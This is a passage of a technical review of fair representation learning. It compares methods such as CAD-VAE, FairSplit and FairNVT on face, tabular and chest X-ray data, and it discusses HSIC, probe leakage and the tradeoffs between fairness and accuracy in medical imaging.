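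In every row, the three codes are independent and the conditional mutual information is zero. A classifier that receives both the target code and the shared code is always right. In two of the three arrangements, the target code alone is useless for predicting a smile.

The relevance term is zero for the first two rows and 0.53 bits for the last, so it favours the most useful target code. But it is higher, at 2 bits, for an ordinary aligned code that puts smile in the target code, gender in the sensitive code and nothing in the shared code. That code leaks 0.278 bits about gender.

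The aligned code's leakage loss is only 0.56 bits worse than that of the code in the last row of the table. The aligned code therefore has the better total unless the leakage loss has more than about two and a half times the weight of the relevance term. In Ma and colleagues' tests on CelebA, accuracy peaked with a weight of 5 on the leakage loss and 60 on the relevance term. Leaving aside the ordinary VAE terms, those weights strongly favour the aligned code, even though it leaks.

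### Results on faces

Ma and colleagues compared CAD-VAE with six other methods, using gender as the sensitive attribute. The target was whether a person was smiling in CelebA and whether they were over 35 in UTKFace. All methods used the same type of encoder with 512 dimensions, and the researchers chose each method's settings to minimise the equalized odds gap. The classifiers for CAD-VAE and FADES received only the target code. The table includes results from both the preprint and the conference version of *CAD-VAE* (Ma, Xiao and colleagues, 2026).

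| Method | CelebA accuracy | Equalized odds gap | Parity gap | UTKFace accuracy | Equalized odds gap | Parity gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FFVAE | 89.2% | 0.076 | 0.072 | 76.6% | 0.269 | 0.201 |
| GVAE | 91.9% | 0.047 | 0.131 | 81.9% | 0.204 | 0.197 |
| ODVAE | 88.6% | 0.039 | 0.103 | 73.6% | 0.165 | 0.210 |
| FairDisCo | 83.9% | 0.074 | 0.051 | 76.6% | 0.266 | 0.200 |
| FairFactorVAE | 91.4% | 0.055 | 0.136 | 72.0% | 0.096 | 0.134 |
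| FADES | 91.8% | 0.034 | 0.135 | 81.2% | 0.059 | 0.139 |
| CAD-VAE, preprint | 92.3% | 0.021 | 0.112 | 81.7% | 0.045 | 0.137 |
| CAD-VAE, conference | 93.9% | 0.021 | 0.065 | 82.8% | 0.045 | 0.137 |

CAD-VAE had the smallest equalized odds gap on both datasets, but not the smallest parity gap on either. Its advantage over FADES on parity is also uncertain. Jang and Wang reported a parity gap of 0.102 for FADES in their own experiments on UTKFace. This is smaller than CAD-VAE's gap, though accuracy was slightly lower at 80.2%.

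The conference version's parity gap of 0.065 on CelebA is hard to reconcile with the other results. About half the faces are smiling, so the parity gap should be within one equalized odds gap of

(difference between groups in actual smiling) × (2 × accuracy − 1).

The figures for FADES imply that the rates of actual smiling among women and men differ by at least 0.12. CAD-VAE's parity gap should then be at least about 0.08. The preprint's figure of 0.112 is consistent with this, so it is safer to use.

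Either way, the parity gaps are too large for a target code that is independent of gender.

Smiling is also an easy target for a method designed to handle correlation. The results imply that smiling and gender share only 0.01 to 0.02 bits in CelebA, compared with about 0.12 bits for attractiveness and gender. Ma and colleagues tested three other targets in the preprint:

| Target | CAD-VAE accuracy | Equalized odds gap | Parity gap | FADES accuracy | Equalized odds gap | Parity gap |
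|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blond hair | 93.9% | 0.105 | 0.137 | 93.0% | 0.118 | 0.153 |
| Young | 84.7% | 0.151 | 0.155 | 83.5% | 0.164 | 0.169 |
| Attractive | 77.3% | 0.268 | 0.290 | 76.3% | 0.308 | 0.346 |

CAD-VAE was better than FADES on all three, but large gaps remained for attractiveness, which overlaps most with gender. On coloured digits, CAD-VAE also did worse as the overlap increased. When the share of training digits with their usual colour rose from 70% to 95%, its accuracy fell from 98.4% to 86.7% and its equalized odds gap grew from 0.076 to 0.141, though it still beat the other methods tested.

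These experiments don't cover targets even more closely tied to gender, such as heavy makeup, or decisions with serious consequences. FADES was also tested on the Adult income data, where it was 84.5% accurate with a parity gap of 0.162. FFVAE had a smaller gap of 0.092 but was only 80.2% accurate.

To test what each loss contributes, Ma and colleagues trained CAD-VAE on features from CLIP, a model that connects images with text. They used FACET, a dataset for measuring fairness in computer vision.

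| Version | Average accuracy | Accuracy for the worst-served group |
|---|---|---|
| Full CAD-VAE | 70.5% | 70.0% |
| Without the leakage loss | 67.7% | 20.4% |
| Without the relevance term | 64.2% | 24.0% |
| Basic VAE objective only | 67.3% | 16.3% |

The two losses appear to work only together, since removing either one eliminates most of the benefit. But every version keeps the third code, so this test can't show whether that code is necessary. FD-VAE's results, which include a version with only two codes, suggest that the third code may contribute little.

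The shared code also seems to contain information that the target and sensitive attribute do not share. When Ma and colleagues replaced a face's sensitive and shared codes with another person's, the edited face gained makeup or a moustache. These features help predict gender but have little to do with smiling.

### Keeping or dropping the shared code

A developer still has to decide whether the final classifier should receive the shared code. In the coin-flip example, the best target code on its own gives 70% accuracy and a parity gap of zero. But its equal opportunity gap is 0.375, because the classifier recognises every smiling man and only 62.5% of smiling women. Adding the shared code raises accuracy to 100% and closes the equal opportunity gap, but it also raises the parity gap to 0.6.

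Dropping the shared code therefore suits demographic parity. It lowers accuracy, but it is a reasonable choice when the labels may reflect prejudice, as labels of attractiveness may.

Keeping the shared code suits equal opportunity if the labels are reliable and the classifier can predict them well. Park and colleagues focused on equal opportunity and equalized odds because the true share of positive labels differed between groups. Yet when they gave the classifier the shared code as learned, the equal opportunity gap was 19.8 points. The label was not clear enough from the images, so the classifier probably also used gender as evidence.

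For equal opportunity, the shared code may reveal gender only to the extent that the label does. Cfair, an adversarial method in the 2021 benchmark, comes closer to this condition than FD-VAE does. It trains one adversary to predict the sensitive attribute among people with a positive label and another among people with a negative label. The encoder has to prevent both from succeeding, but it can preserve differences between the two label groups. FD-VAE's extra layer has to hide gender across everyone at once, which is the condition for parity.

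All three methods with a shared code also need target labels to train the encoder, because what counts as shared depends on the target. A new target therefore requires retraining the encoder, unlike with FFVAE.

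## Splitting a classifier's embedding into fair and sensitive parts

The methods with a shared code train a decoder to rebuild each face, but a developer who only wants predictions doesn't need the rebuilt faces. FairNVT (April 2026) and FairSplit (October 2026) don't use a decoder. They split a classifier's embedding, the list of numbers from which its final layers compute a prediction, into one part for the target and one for the sensitive attribute. Both can build on a large pretrained vision model such as CLIP.

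Embeddings from such models reveal personal attributes such as gender and age. Shkabrii and colleagues, who developed FairSplit, trained ordinary classifiers on frozen CLIP features to predict attributes such as smiling. A linear probe then recovered gender from the embeddings with 98 to 99% accuracy. *TrustCLIP* (2026) used an image generator to rebuild photographs from CLIP features, and the rebuilt photographs preserved people's apparent gender, skin tone and age. Brain-scan models have the same problem. In *Quantifying privacy risks in foundation model representations of brain MRI* (2026), a classifier predicted sex from the frozen embeddings of five such models with 68 to 95% accuracy.

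### How FairSplit divides an embedding

FairSplit trains an encoder and a linear classifier together. It also maintains a mask with a 1 or a 0 for each dimension of the embedding. Dimensions with a 1 form the fair part, and those with a 0 form the sensitive part. The classifier receives only the fair part.

After each training step, FairSplit updates the mask by comparing two kinds of variation in each dimension. V_class is the sum of squared distances between people's values and the average for their target class, such as smiling people. V_group is the same sum calculated with the average for each person's gender. The mask value is

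b = V_group / (V_class + V_group),

which minimises b² × V_class + (1 − b)² × V_group. FairSplit smooths this value over many steps and sets the mask to 1 if the result is above 0.5. A dimension therefore joins the fair part if the target explains more of its variation than gender does.

Here are two invented dimensions for four people:

| Person | Dimension 1 | Dimension 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Smiling woman | 10 | 9 |
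| Smiling man | 8 | 3 |
| Unsmiling woman | 2 | 7 |
| Unsmiling man | 0 | 1 |

In dimension 1, the smiling people average 9 and the others average 1. Everyone is 1 away from their class average, so V_class is 4. The women average 6 and the men average 4, so everyone is 4 away from their group average and V_group is 64. The mask value is 64/68 = 0.94, which puts dimension 1 in the fair part. In dimension 2, V_class is 36 and V_group is 4, so the mask value is 0.10 and dimension 2 goes in the sensitive part.

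Dimension 1 still reveals everyone's gender, because only women have the values 10 and 2. The mask compares how strongly each attribute affects a dimension, but it doesn't measure whether the dimension still carries information about the weaker one. It also can't close the data gap. In the example with correlated coins, a dimension that copies the smile perfectly has a V_class of zero, so it always stays in the fair part and keeps its 0.278 bits of information about gender.

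Other parts of the training objective therefore have to change the embedding itself. One term pulls values in the fair part towards their class averages and values in the sensitive part towards their group averages. Another term reduces the statistical dependence between the fair part and gender.

### Measuring dependence with HSIC

FairSplit measures dependence with the Hilbert–Schmidt Independence Criterion (HSIC), which Gretton and colleagues introduced in 2005. Ordinary covariance detects only linear relationships. *Self-Supervised Learning with Kernel Dependence Maximization* (2021) explains that HSIC applies a nonlinear transformation to each variable, then measures the size of the covariances between the transformed values.

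In practice, a function called a kernel replaces the transformation by giving a similarity score to each pair of people. FairSplit uses a Gaussian kernel, which is 1 for identical embeddings and falls towards zero as the distance between them grows. For two groups of equal size, HSIC is then

(average similarity among women + average similarity among men − 2 × average similarity between women and men) / 8.

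FairSplit also normalises this quantity, but the principle is the same.

The earlier example dimension, which is 0 for every man, −1 for half the women and 1 for the other half, has zero covariance with gender. With a similarity of exp(−distance²/2), the average similarity is 1 among men, 0.57 among women and 0.61 between the two groups, so HSIC is about 0.04 and detects the dependence. A linear kernel, which multiplies the two values, would give zero. *Nonparametric Independence Testing for Small Sample Sizes* (2014) notes that HSIC with linear kernels tests only for linear relationships.

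With a Gaussian kernel, HSIC is zero only when the variables are independent, but a probe can still succeed when HSIC is tiny. A fine enough probe could always read the earlier income code, yet the same kernel gives an HSIC of about three billionths for it, which is far too small to influence training.

FairSplit applies HSIC to the two parts with opposite signs. Training minimises

ρ_f × HSIC(fair part, gender) − ρ_s × HSIC(sensitive part, gender),

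where ρ_f and ρ_s are weights. The second term rewards the encoder for putting gender information in the sensitive part. Shkabrii and colleagues argue that this gives the information somewhere to go, so less of it remains in the fair part. However, nothing in the term prevents the encoder from storing a copy in both parts.

In their tests, the sensitive part did help. On CelebA, with attractiveness as the target, an ordinary classifier had a parity gap of 0.528. Penalising HSIC across the whole embedding reduced the gap to 0.266. Adding the mask reduced it to 0.222, and adding the terms that act on the sensitive part reduced it to 0.183, with little further change in predictive performance.

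### What the bound covers

Shkabrii and colleagues proved that

gap in average scores ≤ c × B × √(K × d) × √HSIC(fair part, sensitive attribute).

Here K is the number of scores the classifier outputs, d is the number of dimensions in the fair part, and B is the largest weight in the classifier's final layer. The constant c is at most √2 divided by the share of people in the smallest group.

The proof relies on the final layer being linear, so that the difference between two groups' average scores equals the layer's weights multiplied by the difference between the groups' average embeddings. HSIC with linear kernels measures how far apart those average embeddings are, and B√(K × d) limits how much the weights can magnify the difference.

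The bound applies to any linear classifier trained on the fair part, but it covers only average scores, known as logits, before the classifier turns them into decisions. Suppose the fair part is a single number and, as in the coin example, 80% of women and 20% of men are smiling:

| | Smiling | Not smiling | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Women | 0.2 | −0.8 | 0 |
| Men | 0.8 | −0.2 | 0 |

The averages are equal, so HSIC with a linear kernel and the bound are both zero. But a classifier that predicts a smile for every positive number still has a parity gap of 0.6. A nonlinear probe can also identify everyone's gender, because each of the four numbers belongs to only one group. The Gaussian kernel that FairSplit uses in training would detect this dependence, but the bound does not measure it.

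The bound also does not cover nonlinear classifiers. When Shkabrii and colleagues replaced the linear layer with a nonlinear one, the parity gap on CelebA rose from 0.183 to 0.231, still well below the 0.537 of an ordinary model with the same nonlinear layer.

On trained models, the bound on the gap in average scores was 2.0 times the actual gap for Adult, 2.4 for CelebA, 5.5 for UTKFace and 14.3 for COMPAS. It was loosest on COMPAS because the smallest group contained only 5% of the people. The number of dimensions appears in the formula because it limits the total size of the weights, but a smaller embedding is not fairer in itself. For an ordinary classifier trained on Adult, reducing the embedding from 512 to 32 dimensions left the parity gap almost unchanged.

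### Accuracy and fairness

Shkabrii and colleagues reported average precision (AP) or F1 instead of accuracy. AP measures how well a classifier ranks positive examples above negative ones, without requiring a cut-off. F1 balances the share of positive predictions that are correct against the share of positive examples the classifier finds.

| Data | Target | Sensitive attribute | AP or F1 | Parity gap | Equal opportunity gap |
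|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adult | Income above $50,000 | Gender | 76.7 → 72.9 | 0.194 → 0.010 | 0.093 → 0.082 |
| COMPAS | Reoffending | Gender and age, four groups | 69.1 → 66.8 | 0.352 → 0.168 | 0.249 → 0.238 |
| CelebA | Attractive | Gender | 84.5 → 80.4 | 0.528 → 0.183 | 0.368 → 0.026 |
| UTKFace | Age, three classes | Race, three groups | 73.8 → 70.4 (F1) | 0.279 → 0.126 | 0.291 → 0.149 |
| FairFace | Aged 30 or over | Gender | 97% of the ordinary model's AP | 0.230 → 0.095 | 0.223 → 0.081 |

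The arrows run from an ordinary classifier to FairSplit. With more than two groups or classes, each gap is the largest one found. The similar losses in AP and F1 on the first four datasets are mostly due to how the researchers chose each method's settings. Among the settings that kept at least 95% of the ordinary model's score on validation data, they chose those with the smallest parity gap.

The Adult result is weaker than it looks. About 31% of the men and 11% of the women have high incomes, so a classifier that detects high earners equally well in both groups should give more positive predictions to men. FairSplit's parity gap was only 0.010, and its error rates were similar for both groups. These figures imply that it gave positive predictions to high-earning men at a rate at most about 10 percentage points higher than to other men.

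Shkabrii and colleagues note that scores on Adult fall in a narrow range below 0.5, the cut-off for a positive prediction. The classifier therefore probably gave few positive predictions to anyone. AP does not show this because it depends only on how the scores are ranked. At the least favourable cut-off, the parity gap was 0.198, so a lender who lowered the cut-off to approve more people could restore most of the gap.

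The CelebA result is more convincing because the gap at the worst cut-off was 0.196, close to the 0.183 at the usual one. But FairSplit still does worse on more correlated data. Another CelebA test varied only the difference between women's and men's rates of smiling. As this difference grew from 5 to 45 percentage points, FairSplit's parity gap grew from 0.007 to 0.203 and its loss of AP grew from 0.9 to 6.7 points.

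The fair part was also useful for a second task. The researchers trained it on frozen CLIP features with high cheekbones as the target, then trained a new linear classifier on it to predict youth, without using gender labels. Compared with an ordinary embedding, the parity gap fell from 0.214 to 0.091 and AP fell from 96.5 to 93.1. This is closer to the original promise of deletion in VAEs, fair predictions for any later target, but the test covers only one additional target and a linear classifier.

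### What probes recovered

Shkabrii and colleagues trained linear and nonlinear probes to recover the sensitive attribute from the fair part. The table gives balanced accuracy, which counts each group equally.

| Data | Chance | Ordinary embedding, linear probe | Fair part, linear probe | Ordinary embedding, nonlinear probe | Fair part, nonlinear probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CelebA, frozen CLIP, four targets | 50% | 98–99% | 50–64% | – | 89–97% |
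| CelebA, smaller encoder, attractiveness | 50% | 85.7% | 88.2% | – | 94.5% |
| Adult | 50% | 71.7% | 60.5% | 79.1% | 78.5% |
| UTKFace | 33% | 69.4% | 48.9% | 68.2% | 60.6% |
| COMPAS | 25% | 45.1% | 25.3% | 48.5% | 35.2% |

In the CelebA models, the sensitive part of FairSplit's embedding predicted gender as well as the full embedding did, so it captured the attribute. However, the fair part still contained much of the same information. With frozen CLIP features, a linear probe on the fair part came close to chance in the best case, while a nonlinear probe was right at least 89% of the time.

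With the smaller encoder, even a linear probe recovered gender more often from the fair part than from an ordinary classifier's whole embedding. This can happen despite the smaller parity gap because HSIC with linear kernels depends on scale. Shrinking every value in the fair part to a tenth reduces this HSIC to a hundredth, but a probe with weights ten times larger can recover gender just as well as before.

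Shkabrii and colleagues state that FairSplit "reduces this dependence rather than removing" the attribute from the representation. They point out that removing it completely would force every classifier to make errors, as parity always does when the target is correlated with the attribute.

*Erasing the Wrong Thing* (He, Li and colleagues, 2026) found a similar difference between linear and nonlinear probes with another method, LEACE. LEACE changes an embedding as little as possible while making the groups' averages equal. The paper applied it to frozen embeddings from CLIP and three other vision models, using 85 pairs of CelebA attributes. On new images, linear probes had an average AUC of 0.54 to 0.55 for the attribute that LEACE was meant to remove, but nonlinear probes reached 0.86 to 0.90.

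He and colleagues also proved that equal averages can create leakage among people with the same target label. In the table of four numbers above, women and men have the same overall average, but the value is 0.2 for smiling women and 0.8 for smiling men. If smiling is more common among women and the numbers still predict smiling linearly, the overall averages can be equal only if women and men differ in this way among smiling people, unsmiling people or both. *Operational Abstractions of Neural Network Concepts via Topological Representations* (2026) likewise found that most editing methods left high leakage among people with the same target label in a dataset of biographies, even though linear leakage was low overall.

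Leakage alone does not show that a classifier relies on the sensitive attribute. *Localising Shortcut Learning in Pixel Space via Ordinal Scoring Correlations* (2025) compared CelebA classifiers trained on biased and balanced data. Training on balanced data gave much higher accuracy for the group with the lowest accuracy, but a linear probe recovered the sensitive attribute almost equally well from both classifiers, with an AUC of 0.97 to 0.99. FairSplit's smaller parity gaps can therefore be real even though its fair part leaks the attribute.

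### FairNVT's adapters and noise

FairNVT starts from a frozen vision transformer, a network that divides an image into patches and processes them together. It adds two sets of small trainable layers, called adapters. One set produces a task embedding, which a classifier uses to predict the target. The other produces a sensitive embedding, which a second classifier uses to predict the sensitive attribute.

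FairSplit withholds the sensitive embedding from the target classifier, but FairNVT limits the embedding's length, adds Gaussian noise to every dimension and joins the result to the task embedding. The target classifier receives this fused embedding both during and after training, with fresh noise each time.

Training also uses three penalties. The first is the squared cosine similarity between the task and sensitive embeddings, which is zero when they are orthogonal. The second is the HSIC between the task embedding and the sensitive attribute. The third directly penalises the parity gap in the target classifier's predicted probabilities.

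On CelebA, with smiling as the target and gender as the sensitive attribute, *FairNVT* reports 93.1% accuracy and a parity gap of 0.091, compared with 89.6% and 0.164 for an ordinary transformer with one adapter. On UTKFace, with gender as the target and age as the sensitive attribute, accuracy was 97.7% and the gap narrowed only from 0.195 to 0.182.

Most of the improvement on CelebA seems to come from the parity penalty. In single runs with two adapters, the parity gap was 0.141 without any penalties or noise, and 0.145 with the orthogonality and HSIC penalties plus noise. With the parity penalty alone it was 0.086, slightly smaller than the full method's 0.091.

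The case for splitting the embedding therefore depends on leakage. The table shows how often attackers, which are neural network probes, recovered gender on CelebA.

| What the attacker receives | Accuracy on gender |
|---|---|
| Task embedding | 68.3% |
| Sensitive embedding without noise | 99.0% |
| Sensitive embedding with noise | 51.7% |
| Fused embedding | 52.1% |
| Fused embedding, attacker with 10 hidden layers | 52.4% |
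| Fused embedding, noise averaged over 5 draws | 63.6% |
| Fused embedding, noise averaged over 50 draws | 92.5% |

The attackers' 52.1% accuracy on the fused embedding greatly understates the leakage. The fused embedding contains the whole task embedding, so an attacker could ignore the noisy half and be right at least 68.3% of the time. (The paper's text reports about 80% for the task embedding, which would make the discrepancy larger.) Even always guessing "woman" would be right for 61% of the standard test set. The noise made it harder for these attackers to learn, even with added hidden layers, but it did not remove the gender information from the task embedding.

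Noise protects the sensitive embedding as long as nobody can obtain many noisy copies of it. In this experiment, the embedding's length was at most 10, and the noise had a standard deviation of 50 in each dimension. Even if all women's embeddings were at one point and all men's were as far away as possible, the best probe could tell them apart correctly only 58% of the time if the groups were of equal size. Averaging 50 noisy copies reduces the standard deviation to about 7 and raises that limit to 92%, close to the accuracy the attacker achieved. A company that lets users submit the same photograph repeatedly and see its noisy embedding each time would therefore lose most of the protection.

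Without noise, an attacker recovered gender from the fused embedding about 99% of the time, whether or not training included the orthogonality and HSIC penalties. This is unsurprising, because the fused embedding then contains a noise-free sensitive embedding trained to predict gender. The task embedding can't safely replace the fused embedding as a shared representation either. *FairNVT* warns that the task embedding may not be reliable as a debiased embedding for other tasks, and that the method does not guarantee complete disentanglement.

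### Why orthogonal parts can share information

Orthogonality describes the angle between two vectors, while independence describes whether one reveals anything about the other. Let g be 1 for women and −1 for men, and suppose that

task embedding = (g, 0), sensitive embedding = (0, g).

The two vectors are at right angles for every person, so their cosine similarity is always zero, yet gender can be fully recovered from either one. FairNVT's HSIC penalty would detect the problem in this task embedding, but its orthogonality penalty would not.

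Independent vectors need not be orthogonal either. If each embedding is a single number, 1 or −1, set by its own coin flip, the two embeddings are independent. But they always point in the same or opposite directions, so their squared cosine similarity is always 1, the highest value the penalty can take.

Some researchers use "orthogonal" to mean that two variables have zero covariance. This is closer to independence but does not guarantee it, as the dimension with values 0, −1 and 1 shows. *Privacy-Preserving Text Sanitization for Distributed Agents Collaboration via Disentangled Representations* (2026) calls orthogonality a "geometric proxy" for disentanglement. Its proof that the two parts are independent requires them to be jointly Gaussian with zero covariance. Penalizing the angle between two vectors does not ensure either condition.

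Other methods make the weights for the target orthogonal to those for the sensitive attribute. *Fairness-Aware Low-Rank Adaptation Under Demographic Privacy Constraints* (2025) penalises overlap between the adapter weights learned for each. But orthogonal weights can still produce correlated outputs. If one set of weights responded only to hair length and the other only to makeup, their outputs would be correlated because hair length and makeup are correlated in the photographs.

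FairSplit provides a test of orthogonality on real images. Its mask assigns each dimension to exactly one part, so the fair and sensitive parts are orthogonal for every photograph without needing an orthogonality penalty. A nonlinear probe still recovered gender from the fair part of the CLIP embeddings 89 to 97% of the time.

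## When removing sensitive information costs accuracy in medical imaging

None of the methods in the previous sections fully separated the target from the sensitive attribute in photographs. Even if one did, removing the sensitive information could make predictions worse. This matters especially in medicine, where a less accurate classifier misses more disease.

### The accuracy limit under demographic parity

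*Inherent Tradeoffs in Learning Fair Representations* (Zhao and Gordon, 2019) proves that if a classifier predicts the positive label at the same rate in two groups, its error rates in those groups add up to at least the difference between the groups' true rates of positive labels. This holds for any encoder.

In the coin-flip example, 80% of women and 20% of men are smiling. Suppose a classifier predicts a smile for the same share, q, of both groups. Each mistake changes the number of predicted smiles by one, so the error rate is at least |0.8 − q| among women and |q − 0.2| among men. Therefore

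error among women + error among men ≥ |0.8 − q| + |q − 0.2| ≥ 0.6.

The groups are the same size, so the overall error rate is at least half of 0.6, or 30%, which gives the 70% limit on accuracy mentioned earlier.

The choice of q determines how errors are split between women and men. At q = 0.5, each group can have an error rate of 30%. At q = 0.8, the classifier can be right about every woman but must be wrong about 60% of men. If women made up 90% of the population, this classifier would be 94% accurate overall, so its high error rate for men would be easy to miss.

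Allowing a parity gap lowers the limit on the sum of the two error rates by the size of the gap. With a gap of 0.2, the error rates in the example must add up to at least 0.4, so accuracy can reach 80%. Parikh and colleagues checked this relaxed limit against 2,040 evaluations on tabular data, and none fell below it.

The bound sets a minimum for total error, but it doesn't show how much accuracy a real classifier loses. In Zhao and Gordon's version of the Adult data, the rates of high income among men and women differ by 0.197, so under parity the two groups' error rates must add up to at least 0.197. An ordinary network's error rates already added up to 0.275. Adversarial training reduced its parity gap from 0.189 to 0.032 and raised the overall error rate only from 15.7% to 16.6%. Making the penalty ten times heavier reduced the gap only slightly more, to 0.028, but raised the error rate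 to 20.1%.

### Three causes of dataset bias

*Rethinking Fair Representation Learning for Performance-Sensitive Tasks* (Jones, De Sousa Ribeiro and colleagues, 2024) considers the broader question of whether removing sensitive information can ever improve predictions. The paper calls a task "performance-sensitive" when the goal is accurate predictions for every group, so equal results don't count as success if they come from making one group's diagnoses worse.

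They divide the information in a medical image into disease features and group features. In a photograph of a skin lesion, the disease features come from the lesion and the group features come from the colour of the surrounding skin. They call a dataset unbiased if the group features do not help predict the label once the disease features are known.

*A Primer on Causal and Statistical Dataset Biases for Fair and Robust Image Analysis* (Jones and Glocker, 2025) distinguishes three ways a dataset can become biased. The examples come from the same paper.

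| Cause | What differs between groups | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Presentation disparity | How the disease looks | Referral policies differ between places, so patients in one place have their ultrasound at a later stage of disease |
| Prevalence disparity | How common the disease is | Unequal access to healthcare makes a disease more common in one racial group |
| Annotation disparity | How accurately people or software assign labels | A language model extracts diagnoses from radiology reports, and makes more mistakes in some languages |

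You can't tell from the data alone which differences a model should ignore. If more men than women in a dataset are diagnosed with a disease, the cause may be physiology, which a doctor would want the model to use, or a history of overlooking the disease in women. Jones and Glocker call this the "no fair lunch" problem: every method for reducing bias relies on causal and ethical assumptions.

### Why a code cannot be both effective and harmless

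Jones and colleagues define two goals for a fair code. It is effective if it contains no information about the sensitive attribute in the training data, and an ordinary model's code would have contained some:

I(ordinary code; attribute) > I(fair code; attribute) = 0.

It is harmless if it keeps everything that the image reveals about the label in the test data:

I(fair code; label) = I(image; label).

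They prove that no code can meet both conditions if the training and test data follow the same distribution. The proof assumes that an ordinary model keeps whatever helps predict the label and discards the rest.

If a fair code is effective, an ordinary model would have kept some sensitive information. By assumption, this means the group features helped to predict the label, so the training data must be biased.

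Now suppose the code is also harmless. The information in the image splits into two parts:

I(image; label) = I(disease features; label) + I(group features; label, given disease features).

The proof assumes that a fair code depends only on the disease features, so the code can contain at most the first part. The code loses nothing only if the second part is zero, which requires unbiased test data. The same distribution can't be both biased and unbiased, so the two goals conflict.

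Two steps of this proof are too strong. First, a fair code can use group features. Suppose half of each sex is ill, and a marking appears only in ill women and healthy men. A code that records only who is ill is independent of sex, but the encoder has to use sex to interpret the marking. Second, an ordinary code can leak the attribute even if the data are unbiased by this definition, as the smile does in the coin-flip example.

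The same conclusion follows from a shorter argument that needs neither step. If a fair code is independent of sex but keeps everything the image reveals about a disease, a classifier can compute the best possible risk estimate from it, so that estimate is also independent of sex. An ordinary model that kept only what the estimate requires would then contain no information about sex either, and there would have been nothing to remove.

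Both arguments still depend on the assumption that ordinary models keep only the information they need, but real networks often keep more. In chest X-ray models that Parikh and colleagues trained, a probe could identify a patient's sex with an AUC of 0.98, even among patients with the same diagnosis. Removing unneeded information might not reduce accuracy, and might even improve it when a model would otherwise learn chance patterns from too little data. Jones and colleagues acknowledge this possibility but doubt that it matters for large networks trained on large datasets.

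### When the test data differ from the training data

Removal can also help if the link between group and disease disappears after training. Suppose a disease appears in 30% of men's X-rays and 10% of women's at one hospital, only because the hospital scanned few of the women who had it. An ordinary model learns to give women lower risk estimates when an image is ambiguous. At a hospital where the true rates are equal, these lower estimates lead to missed diagnoses in women, which a model that ignored sex could avoid. Removal would not have this advantage if the link stayed the same and something else changed, such as the scanner used for all patients.

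However, even the right kind of shift doesn't guarantee a benefit. The disease features are correlated with sex at the first hospital, so making the code independent of sex there may distort those features. The model would then be less accurate at the second hospital too.

### Tests on X-rays, skin and retinas

*The Role of Subgroup Separability in Group-Fair Medical Image Classification* (Jones, Roschewitz and Glocker, 2023) tested these ideas on eleven combinations of dataset and sensitive attribute, drawn from five datasets. Each model had to distinguish patients with any of the recorded diseases from those with none. The table shows how well separate classifiers in the paper could predict each attribute from the images.

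| Images | Dataset | Attributes, with AUC for predicting them |
|---|---|---|
| Retina photographs | PAPILA | Sex 0.64, age 0.81 |
| Skin images | HAM10000 | Sex 0.72, age 0.80 |
| Skin images | Fitzpatrick17k | Skin type 0.89 |
| Chest X-rays | CheXpert | Age 0.92, race 0.94, sex 0.98 |
| Chest X-rays | MIMIC-CXR | Age 0.93, race 0.95, sex 0.99 |

The researchers treated the original data as unbiased and created three biased versions, each altering the data for half the ill patients in one group. The group was either women, patients aged 60 or over, non-white patients or patients with darker skin. The researchers blurred these patients' images to imitate a presentation disparity, deleted the images to imitate a prevalence disparity, and relabelled the patients as healthy to imitate an annotation disparity. They trained three models on every version: an ordinary model, an adversarial model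 and a model from *Conditional Learning of Fair Representations* (2019), which hides the sensitive attribute only among patients with the same label. They used five random seeds each, for a total of 660 training runs, and always tested on unbiased data.

When the training data were also unbiased, adversarial removal either reduced each group's accuracy or left it about the same in all eleven combinations. Accuracy fell most where the attribute was hardest to predict from the image, perhaps because the features that indicate it there are closely tied to those that indicate disease.

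With biased training data, removing sensitive information improved accuracy for the altered group mainly when the bias came from blurring and the attribute was easy to predict. It gave little benefit when the bias came from deleting or relabelling patients. When the attribute was hard to predict, removal made predictions substantially worse for both groups. The method that hides the attribute only among patients with the same label showed the same pattern.

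The 2023 study helps explain why easily predicted attributes are different. It mislabelled a quarter of the ill patients in one group as healthy and trained ordinary models on the result. When the AUC for predicting the group was below 0.9, accuracy did not fall significantly, because the model could not tell the groups apart and learned mostly from the correct labels. Above 0.9, the model could learn a separate rule for the mislabelled group, and that group's accuracy fell more. There is therefore more lost accuracy for removal to recover when the attribute is easy to predict.

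But the combinations with an AUC above 0.9 are also exactly the ones that use chest X-rays, so the type of image or the size of the dataset could explain part of the pattern. The success with blurred images may not carry over to real presentation disparities, because real differences in how a disease looks rarely come with a marker as clear as blur. In the altered data, artificial blur always meant an ill patient from one group, so hiding the group also discouraged the model from using blur as a sign of disease.

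It is also uncertain how much information the adversarial models removed. Jones and colleagues chose settings at which the training adversary was about as accurate as always guessing the larger group. But the experiments on tabular data showed that a stronger probe can detect information that a training adversary misses.

### Stride-Net's fairer X-ray diagnoses

*Stride-Net* (Rashid, Imam and colleagues, 2026) reports the opposite for chest X-rays, where removing sensitive information made predictions both fairer and more accurate. The model divides an X-ray into patches and learns a mask that selects the patches most relevant to the diagnosis. One loss aligns these patches with a numerical description of the diagnosis from BioBERT, a language model trained on biomedical text. Another loss trains the encoder to prevent an adversary from predicting race or gender.

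The paper calls this disentanglement, but the model has no separate code for the sensitive attribute. The training objective as printed also rewards a second classifier for predicting that attribute from the same patches, which seems to work against the adversary.

Rashid and colleagues tested Stride-Net on the label "No Finding", which marks an X-ray with no visible disease. They measured fairness with two ratios, both equal to 1 when all groups receive the same treatment:

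accuracy ratio = lowest group accuracy / highest group accuracy,

true-positive ratio = average over labels of (lowest group true-positive rate / highest group true-positive rate).

The table compares Stride-Net with an ordinary vision transformer, ViT-B, which has the same basic architecture.

| Dataset | Groups | Accuracy | Accuracy ratio | True-positive ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MIMIC-CXR | Race | 77.2% → 80.5% | 0.943 → 0.922 | 0.767 → 0.870 |
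| CheXpert | Race | 85.3% → 87.5% | 0.938 → 0.927 | 0.751 → 0.803 |
| MIMIC-CXR | Race and gender | 78.0% → 80.6% | 0.761 → 0.879 | 0.377 → 0.705 |
| CheXpert | Race and gender | 88.9% → 90.9% | 0.837 → 0.897 | 0.433 → 0.466 |

Accuracy and the true-positive ratio improved in every row, but the accuracy ratio became slightly worse for race. The largest improvement, from 0.377 to 0.705, is partly due to a weak starting point. An ordinary ResNet-18, a smaller and older type of network, had a true-positive ratio of 0.685 on the same data. Its accuracy ratio of 0.918 was also better than Stride-Net's.

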